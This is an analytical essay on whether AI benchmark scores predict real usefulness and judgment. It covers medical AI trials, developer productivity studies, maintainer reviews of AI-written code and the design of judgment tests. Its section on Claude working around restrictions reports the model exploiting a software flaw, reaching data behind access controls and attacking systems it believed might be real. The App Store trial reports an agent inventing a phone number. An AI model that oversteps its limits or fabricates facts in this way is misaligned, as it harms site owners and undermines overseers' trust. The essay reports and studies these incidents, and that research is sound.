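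The researchers could check some of the testing decisions because they offered tests for malaria, anemia and urinary infections to patients with relevant symptoms. After reading the model's comments, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anemia and 15 for urinary infections, but only one of each was positive. Testing 27 symptomatic patients at random would have found about three cases of anemia. With numbers this small, finding only one could be chance, but there is no sign that the model directed tests to the right people.

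The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, despite instructions to be concise and focus on the most important issues. According to an analysis that used GPT-5 to classify them, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Of those, 58% brought the plan closer, compared with 53% of all recommendations, so the workers had almost no success in filtering out unhelpful advice.

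Abaluck and colleagues also approximated a full-information control by replacing the health worker's notes on the patient's symptoms with the physician's and asking the model for new comments. Its recommendations about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem, although the physician's notes may have been incomplete too.

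Three academic physicians who read the notes for 59 of the patients judged that the model's comments reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a reduction of 4 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academics may have been better at judging long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have known that more aggressive treatment wouldn't work for these patients. A trial that relied only on reviewers of written notes would have reported a clear success.

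### The Penda clinics in Kenya

The best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician types up a visit. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and, for a serious concern, a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

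Penda described this as a quality improvement study, but it randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the results for the main part of the study.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Fewer errors per 100 visits |
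|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 9 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 4 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 6 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7 |

These are substantial gains, though the figures imply that about half of the visits with AI Consult still included a treatment error. OpenAI paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors, but random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much that could have affected the results. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes, a limitation that the Nigerian results show can matter a lot. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may come from better records rather than better care.

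Patients reported little difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered, and patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who received an inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

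A later trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), measured patient outcomes more carefully. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, for instance because their symptoms didn't resolve. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

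Michigan Public (2026) reports the 23% without mentioning that the raw figures point slightly the other way. The adjustment is reasonable, because the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. Still, the trial is best read as ruling out a large benefit but not a small one. Treatment failures were so rare that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, a co-author told Michigan Public.

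Reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. So at Penda, unlike in Kano, the main obstacle seems to have been that clinicians didn't fully follow good advice. But the two studies used different standards, and advice that looks sensible on paper might have been rated lower if a second physician had examined the patients.

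### Software developers

Raman and colleagues contrast medicine with programming, where they think benchmarks represent real use well because a test can reproduce the working environment. A 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a reason to doubt this. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which did well on programming benchmarks at the time.

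The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Like the health workers in Kano, they misjudged whether the model had helped.

In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, although neither result was statistically significant. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the real saving may have been larger. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, but it shows that good scores on programming tests don't guarantee faster work.

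### What a trial can say about a benchmark

Because the trial was randomized, it supports a firm conclusion that giving Penda's clinicians AI Consult reduced the number of errors raters found in their notes. But the product combined GPT-4o with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines, coloured warnings and a campaign to persuade clinicians to take the warnings seriously. The trial can't show how much the model contributed, or what would have happened with a model that scored higher or lower on exams.

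The benefit appeared to grow while the model stayed the same. Treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, when Penda was still improving the tool and had not begun coaching clinicians to use it, and by 13% afterwards. The margins of error overlap, so part of this change may be chance. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because clinicians find it hard to act on advice that arrives after they have spoken to the patient. A slower model with better exam scores might therefore have helped less.

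Testing whether higher scores lead to better user outcomes would require randomly assigning people to stronger and weaker models within the same product. The Oxford trial came close. On its own, GPT-4o chose the best course of action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 did. But the published test statistics imply that the groups using each of the three models were all within about two points of the controls, and so within about four points of each other. This is direct evidence that a model's lead on a task can disappear when people use it. However, the models differed in many ways besides their scores, and all of them belong to one generation.

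A cleaner experiment would compare two versions of one model, before and after training that raises its exam scores. Measuring rare outcomes such as treatment failure would be impractical, because the trial would need about four times the 139,000 people estimated for Penda if the stronger version's advantage over the weaker one were half of AI Consult's possible advantage over no AI. Scenarios are much cheaper. Oxford's participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and a trial with 600 answers per group, as at Oxford, would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points.

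## Observation of deployed systems: field tests, reviews of work and incidents

Researchers can study the work people already do with AI models every day, which can reveal rare outcomes that randomized trials are often too small to detect. They can put benchmark questions to models in users' own chats, ask experts to review finished work, or examine cases that went wrong. Observation also helps because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. But researchers can't control who uses the model or for what, so it is often hard to tell whether the model's poor judgment caused a bad result.

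### Benchmark questions in users' own chats

Researchers usually send each benchmark question to a model that has no memory of earlier conversations, but chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can draw on a user's past chats or searches. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) describes a field test for Stanford's RegLab in which the researchers paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy the replies into a survey. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user's history.

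Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and the replies varied much more in users' chats than in the laboratory runs. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of laboratory replies but 35% of replies in users' chats, and Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%. The other four prompts were benchmark questions, two of them medical questions from MMLU. On one of these, different users received all four possible answers.

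To estimate how much a published score would change, the researchers simulated ten users by adding either old chats or a personal description to each of 514 MMLU questions. The four earlier questions couldn't show this, especially since the researchers had chosen ones whose answers already varied in the laboratory. Scores varied across the simulated users by about as much as the 3.7-percentage-point gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any ordinary run.

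Wang and colleagues conclude that personalization could completely reorder a leaderboard. That is more plausible for one person's experience than for an average over many users. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a range of 3.7 points among ten users implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the average of the ten would be uncertain by only about 0.4 points. Such averages could still separate the first model from the fifth, but they couldn't reliably separate the top two, which were 0.6 points apart. That gap would be too small to be reliable even without personalization, because a score on 514 questions has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

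A user's old chats shouldn't affect the answer to a medical exam question, so a model that gets the question wrong because of them has failed at relevance triage. The simulation comes close to isolating this failure, because the same question without the chats serves as a control. But some variation in the answers is due to chance. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with the added chats that it hadn't given in ten ordinary runs. Even without the chats, an answer that a model gives one time in ten has nearly a one-in-four chance of being absent from the first ten runs and appearing in the next ten.

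The field test can't separate the effect of a user's history from that of any instructions or tools the chat apps add. More varied recommendations may also be an improvement, since a vegetarian and a steak lover should get different restaurant suggestions.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on the code it writes. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, may want more than code that passes the tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they normally would, without telling them which changes came from AI. These changes came from five models, the newest of which, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

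METR reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Its *Notes* list no later round of reviews up to mid-November. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, which raised a rate of 34% to 50%. After this adjustment, the share of problems solved to the maintainers' satisfaction was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before it.

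METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model succeeds only half the time.

| Model | According to the tests | According to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

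Both measures put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, but GPT-5 is second on one and joint last on the other. These estimates are unstable because most of the tasks are similar in length, and five models are too few to say how well test scores predict acceptance. METR is more confident that the tests overstate how much usable work the models do. Test scores also rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance, but that difference could be due to chance. It shrank to 4 points a year when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

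### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more of its changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect.

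A change that doesn't solve the problem is usually a failure of skill that the tests were too weak to catch. Ignoring a project's standards is closer to a failure of judgment, because the standards are visible in the surrounding code and should affect the answer even if the request doesn't mention them. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of these problems, which suggests that the models often have the skill to meet the standards but don't recognize that they should. Long-winded code, however, may be a habit rather than a failure of judgment.

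*SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a typical requirement of this kind. A proposed change to Pydantic, a software library, added a new way to handle extra fields, and a reviewer was concerned about compatibility. Code could do what the request asked and still fail to meet that requirement. When the researchers wrote separate tests for reviewers' requirements, many changes that passed the ordinary tests failed the separate ones.

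Maintainers' reviews can't show whether models decline or ask for help when they should. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) explains that the makers of SWE-bench Verified included only problems that an accepted change had already solved, and had engineers remove any that were underspecified. This selection left out cases where a model should decline to make a change or ask for missing information.

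METR's reviews were also unrealistic in ways that partly offset each other. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers can usually revise their work. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. In an earlier round, described in METR's *Research Update* (2025), missing tests were one of the main faults in the code. That round had 18 tasks that called for much longer changes, and the code often worked but wasn't usable as it stood.

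### Changes submitted to real projects

*VeeReview* (2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 changes that AI agents submitted to real projects, and cites a study in which projects rejected 46% of such submissions. Relevance was one of the study's categories of reasons for rejection.

The rejection rate is a poor measure of judgment because projects reject changes for many reasons. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected changes. About 36% had visible technical failures, while 31% were duplicates, had gone inactive or were rejected for similar process reasons. For the other 33%, there was too little evidence to determine the cause. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that most changes that maintainers had labeled as low-quality AI work came with no stated reason. Some of the stated reasons amounted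 to "looks AI to me".

Acceptance doesn't prove that a change is good either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 accepted changes meant to make software run faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 accepted changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes, so if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would.

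Comparisons with people are also tricky because people and agents have different standing in a project, and many people can approve their own work. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects accepted 80% of the human changes and 41% of the agents'. Someone other than the author accepted 35% of the human changes and 39% of the agents', so outside reviewers don't account for the gap.

These studies are useful for deciding how carefully to check an agent's code, but they don't isolate judgment. The agents and the people didn't work on the same tasks, and code may need a later fix because of a coding mistake, a misunderstood request or missing information.

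### Twenty-eight deployments

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness is systematic. They analysed 28 documented cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and found three recurring failures.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy displacement | Something easy to measure stands in for what matters | AI-written code does well on tests, but about 40% of solutions have security flaws |
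| Temporal collapse | People mistake short-term results for lasting ability | Students complete tasks with ChatGPT but may not be able to do similar ones alone |
| Distributional concealment | A good average hides failures for some groups | A health program enrolled too few Black patients |

Their main text gives no procedure for finding or selecting the cases, so the claim of a recurring pattern is hard to assess. Suppose 1,000 organizations adopt high-scoring systems and 30 are disappointed. A researcher looking for disappointments could collect 28, and the list would look much the same if 800 organizations had been disappointed. It would also leave out any successes like the Penda clinics. The cases show that such failures happen in several fields, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

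Several cases also have little to do with exam-style benchmarks or generative AI, including COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal sentencing, and Epic's model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic's model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. These are good examples of systems that did worse in use than their developers' tests suggested, but we can't infer from them whether a language model that does well on GPQA will notice a missing fact.

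The paper's own definition of usefulness sets a stricter standard than most short case descriptions can meet. It defines utility as a change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before using it

The "before" figure can also be how the person would perform at the same time without help. A miss rate of 67% is alarming, but it doesn't show whether doctors would have caught more or fewer of the patients without the model. Mondal and Bhardwaj similarly acknowledge that monitoring in healthcare may reveal a failure without showing whether the model, the clinician's use of it or the local workflow was the cause.

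Invented legal citations are the clearest failures of judgment on the list, because a model that can't find a real case can report that instead. The evidence on students' learning is important for schools, but it is about effects on users, not the model's judgment. A model with excellent judgment might still leave students less able to work alone.

### When Claude worked around restrictions

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access control or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live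 web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

In most of the cases, Claude couldn't finish its task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence", according to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026). The tasks the report describes in detail were ordinary, such as searching the web and filling in forms.

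These cases are better evidence of judgment than a rejected piece of code, because Claude clearly had the skill to continue and its mistake was deciding to do so. In HiL-Bench, agents that lacked a fact often guessed when they could have asked. In the kitchenware shop, the equivalent mistake would be getting into a sales system without the manager's permission to find the missing purchase date. Right-or-wrong marking may encourage the underlying tendency to continue, but a set of incidents can't show whether higher-scoring models make such mistakes more or less often.

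According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about the target and the permitted actions might have prevented some of the cases, but also notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. Much of practical judgment is handling such tasks, so these cases are still partly failures of the model's judgment.

Developers can learn more from an incident by replaying it with one detail changed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. Claude may have had no reason to doubt the instructions, or it may have gone ahead despite signs that the systems were real.

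Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude was not in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, so the false premise can't fully explain the behavior, at least in that case. This is much better evidence of poor judgment than the original incident, although the model was running without its usual safeguards and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

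### How rare is rare?

The number of incidents means little without the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which gives a rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

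The second figure makes the incidents look about 2,500 times rarer, but Claude's behavior hadn't changed. The wider scan included many transcripts in which Claude had no opportunity to do anything similar. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access and selected only 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for closer review.

Rates from routine monitoring can understate how often a model circumvents the restrictions it runs into. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of one of Anthropic's reports on a new model, states that Claude Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. If only one output in 1,000 involved a restriction that stood in the model's way, the rate among those outputs could be as high as 10%. An organization that plans to give an agent many restrictions needs to know the rate among those outputs.

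### Logs of ordinary conversations

Conversation logs include requests that went well, so they could provide the missing denominator. They have already shown that flawed requests are common. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, note that analyses of logs have found that users often give incomplete instructions. The estimate that 13% of questions in real chats contain a false presupposition also comes from such data. Neither finding shows how well models respond to these requests.

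Developers can use conversation logs to find and work on faults in a model's judgment, whatever its scores on capability benchmarks. traeai's *How do people seek guidance from Claude?* (2026) summarizes a study in which Anthropic examined a million conversations to see how Claude responds to people seeking guidance, including how often it is sycophantic. Anthropic used the findings in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

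It is harder to judge whether a model asks, declines or corrects users often enough. Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question in 50 of 1,000 conversations. If those were the only 50 requests that lacked a necessary fact, it asked every time it needed to. If 200 requests lacked one, it missed at least 150 of them. It might also have asked all 50 questions about requests that were already complete. To find out which happened, someone has to read the requests and decide what each one needed, and the log may not contain enough information to tell what the user had in mind.

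Researchers can ask the users instead. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a research assistant called MySQA did very well on artificial data, so its developers watched 21 computer scientists use it with their own questions. The participants corrected the system's wrong conclusions about them and chose which of its proposed actions it should take. This directly checks relevance triage, because the person who made the request decides what matters. But each session took 90 minutes, so the method would be slow to apply to thousands of conversations.

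Public logs also come from an unusual group of users. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that WildChat's roughly one million conversations came from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. A shop manager with customers' details in her emails would be less likely to accept that offer, so messy threads like hers, the kind of request that matters most here, are probably underrepresented.

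Users also change over time. *Show or Tell?*, by Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, analysed 211,000 real queries to study how people change the way they make requests. If the manager learns to include the purchase date, the assistant will make fewer mistakes even if its judgment stays the same. People may start giving better models harder work, which would hide an improvement. Developers of AI products also update the instructions and tools around a model, sometimes at the same time as the model itself.

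A developer could remove most of these differences by sending the same logged requests to an old and a new version of a model, with identical instructions and tools. This would compare their first replies fairly, but it would work less well for the rest of a conversation, because the logged user was answering the old model. If the new model asked for the purchase date, the log might not contain an answer.

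## Building and checking tests of judgment

A conversation log may not show whether a request needed a clarifying question, a correction or a plain answer. A test avoids that problem because its author decides what each request contains. But a test can easily give top marks to a model with one crude habit, such as always asking for more information.

### Designing a test of refund requests

Suppose a test author takes 50 email threads that lack the purchase date and counts how often a model asks for it. A model that asks every time, without reading the policy, scores 100%. The author therefore also needs threads where the model should answer without asking, and the easiest way to get them is to restore the date in each of the 50. If the model can still ask for the date, these complete versions show how often it asks needlessly. They also serve as the full-information control.

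The author also has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake. The table compares three imaginary models that always calculate the refund correctly when they have the date. The third model asks for the date in 40 of the 50 threads where it is missing, and asks needlessly in 5 of the 50 complete threads. In the last column, a right response earns 1 point, a needless question loses 1 and an invented refund loses 3.

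| Model | Correct refunds | Missing dates caught | Both, with costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 50 | 0 | −100 |
| Always asks | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Usually tells the threads apart | 45 | 40 | +50 |

If the test scores only correct refunds, as an exam would, the model that always answers ranks first, and if it scores only whether models catch missing dates, the model that always asks does. The best of the three models ranks first only when the test includes threads with and without the date, and penalizes both answering when the date is missing and asking when it is there.

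That result depends on how many requests lack the date. With the same costs, always answering would be the best policy in a shop where fewer than about 6% do, because the third model's needless questions would outweigh the mistakes it prevented. Testers should therefore publish the two error rates separately, so that buyers can apply their own mix of requests and costs. Here, the third model missed 20% of gaps and questioned 10% of complete threads.

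The author must also be able to defend the answer key. A missing date is a good case because the refund depends on it under the policy. But if the customer wrote that the machine was "last week's birthday present", a sensible assistant might not ask for it. People who didn't write the threads should say what they would do with each one, and the author should fix or drop any that prove ambiguous. This can remove a lot of material. When Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam, they audited 251 groups of questions that people could solve and discarded 115 for ambiguity, wrong answers or similar faults.

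Replies that score higher should also lead to better outcomes for users, since a reply can pass the test and still lead the manager to pay the wrong refund. The author could easily check this by showing the marked replies to shop managers and recording what refund each would pay. If replies with full marks led to as many wrong refunds as the others, the marking scheme would be giving credit for the wrong qualities.

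Finally, the author should run each thread several times. In a single run, a model that always misses the same 10 dates looks the same as one that misses a different 10 each time. The manager could learn which dates to check for the first model, but would have to check all of the second model's work.

Existing tests often lack some of these features. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that they systematically neglected robustness and whether models recognize their own uncertainty.

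### Being right every time

Humanity's First Exam uses repetition to measure how reliably models answer correctly. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Each model answers every prompt six times. The strictest score estimates the chance that a model would be right in all 16 attempts at a family, four per prompt.

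The calculation penalizes occasional mistakes heavily. If a model is right five times out of six on one prompt, there are 15 ways to draw four of its six answers, and only 5 of those contain no mistake, so the prompt scores 5/15, or 33%. If the model is perfect on the other three prompts, the whole family also scores 33%, although 23 of its 24 answers were right.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
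|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does better because it usually fails the same few prompts on every attempt. Across the 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from prompts a model always failed, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right.

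Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail close variants of it. In most cases where a leading model failed a prompt, it passed the other variants. A test of judgment with only one version of each problem could therefore be misleading about how a model would handle similar problems in deployment, such as customer emails.

The strict scores don't show that models are less reliable than people, because nobody asked people to answer 16 times. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, while the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one model had gotten wrong during development, so these failures should be less common in ordinary use.

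The exam also mostly tests skill. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. Only 8% came from accepting a false premise or from answering the familiar version of a puzzle that had been changed, which are closer to failures of judgment.

A finding by Kelly and colleagues shows why a test needs cases where a plain answer is right. When Anthropic's models failed a prompt, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Anthropic's models might be better at detecting when they are wrong, or they might equally hedge all the time. The researchers note that they can't tell which, because they didn't label hedging in the correct answers.

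### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, a public test from OpenAI, comes closer to measuring practical judgment. National Law Review's *HealthBench* describes 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all. The test's seven themes include asking for context and responding under uncertainty.

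Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful behavior. In an invented example, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child but doesn't mention the child's weight or age. A reply might earn 8 points for asking about them and 10 for explaining when a fever needs urgent care, and lose 9 for stating an exact dose anyway. The score is the reply's total points divided by the 18 positive points available.

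| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks and gives the warning | 8 + 10 | 100% |
| Asks, gives the warning and states a dose | 8 + 10 − 9 | 50% |
| Gives the warning and states a dose | 10 − 9 | 6% |

This kind of marking can give credit for a question, a caution and useful advice in the same reply, which a single right-or-wrong verdict can't do. But HealthBench doesn't pair each conversation with a version that includes the missing facts. If a model doesn't ask about a child's weight, the score doesn't show whether the cause was poor judgment or missing knowledge that the dose depends on weight.

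GPT-4.1 originally did the marking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the model's verdicts agreed with physicians' about as often as physicians agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the marking follows the physicians' criteria, but not that people make better decisions after reading higher-scoring replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores, out of 100. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench, and HealthBench Professional is a separate test of work clinicians bring to a model.

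| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

Long replies have more chances to satisfy a grading criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Without the penalty, a developer could raise the score by training a model to include everything that might be relevant.

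Progress on the original HealthBench has nearly stopped. In an older OpenAI chart, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and o3 59.8%, apparently without a length adjustment. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score is 56.9%, but the set-ups may differ, so this doesn't show that it is worse than o3. OpenAI believes that leading models are approaching HealthBench's "noise ceiling", beyond which differences in score mostly reflect inconsistent marking. That ceiling can be far below 100%, because physicians disagree and no model could guess every point that a particular physician wanted to see.

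An average score can also hide weak spots. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the models of the time did a third worse on HealthBench's worst-case measure and were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for context. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes clear progress since then. Physicians with unlimited time and web access, but no AI, wrote replies to health conversations. A separate panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than the physicians to fail to ask for needed context.

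This result suggests that models can learn to hold back. But it comes from the developer, and the panel judged the replies, not what patients did after reading them. OpenAI also turns physicians' feedback into the criteria it uses to measure and improve its models. If those physicians overvalue some habit, such as long lists of precautions, the models may learn it and score higher for it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for a version of that model set up for clinicians. The models may write better replies, or the criteria may reward details that an experienced doctor leaves out on purpose. OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional predict gains on its other unpublished tests much better than gains on older versions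 do, but those tests could share the same bias, so only user outcomes could settle the question.

### Can AI models mark judgment?

Most large tests of judgment rely on an AI model to mark free-text replies. Random mistakes by this judge are less of a problem than bias. If two models handle 80% and 60% of requests well, a judge that misjudges a random tenth of all replies would score them at 74% and 58%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. If the judge's only fault is accepting half of the second model's bad replies because they are long and polished, it would score both models at 80%.

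*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges. In the main task, the models chose between a correct answer and a version with one planted fault: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. The researchers also polished the wording, padded the weaker answer and swapped the order of the two answers to see whether the verdicts changed.

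Most of the judges scored over 90% on most of these measures. On 245 items that at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall, at 89.7%, compared with 80.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Sonnet noticed only 59.2% of the missing qualifications, while Haiku noticed 70.5%. Guessing would catch half. On another difficult set, which the researchers built without looking at the judges' mistakes, the two judges best at noticing missing qualifications were among the bottom three overall.

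Seven judges are too few to establish a general rule, and newer models may do better. But the weakness matters here because a good reply about the refund may differ from a bad one only in a sentence saying that the old policy no longer applies. A judge with excellent overall accuracy could miss the absence of that sentence from the bad reply and award the points.

Narrow criteria make the judge's job easier. Deciding whether a reply says the policy has lapsed takes less discernment than deciding which of two replies is better. But narrow criteria cover only what their author thought of. Whatever the method, people should also mark a sample of replies, and the authors should publish the judge's agreement with them for each kind of verdict, because high overall agreement could come entirely from easy cases.

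### Whole tasks and real jobs

Some mistakes come up only partway through long tasks, where no test author has planned for them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an agent one or a few long, messy tasks in real settings and studying the records of its work closely. People may step in when something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent, as long as they document what they did.

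In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it on Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it 10 days later. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied. The agent succeeded by the main measure, which was whether Apple published the app.

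The records show more mixed judgment. The agent asked for help when it couldn't find login details it had already received. When Apple's form required a phone number, which nobody had given the agent, it made one up. Apple approved the app anyway, so a test that scored only the result would have missed the made-up number.

The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to make up the number. They had told it that they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, which penalized asking for help but not inventing an answer. A scoring rule with the same imbalance would favor a model that always answers.

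Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't rank models, because one model's results may vary more between runs than they differ from another model's. The method is also designed to find the most an agent can do, whereas a buyer who cares about judgment needs to know what the agent usually does. Its best use here is finding mistakes worth testing for. For the phone number, a benchmark author could write 100 forms that ask for one, supply the number for half of them, and measure how often different agents invent one.

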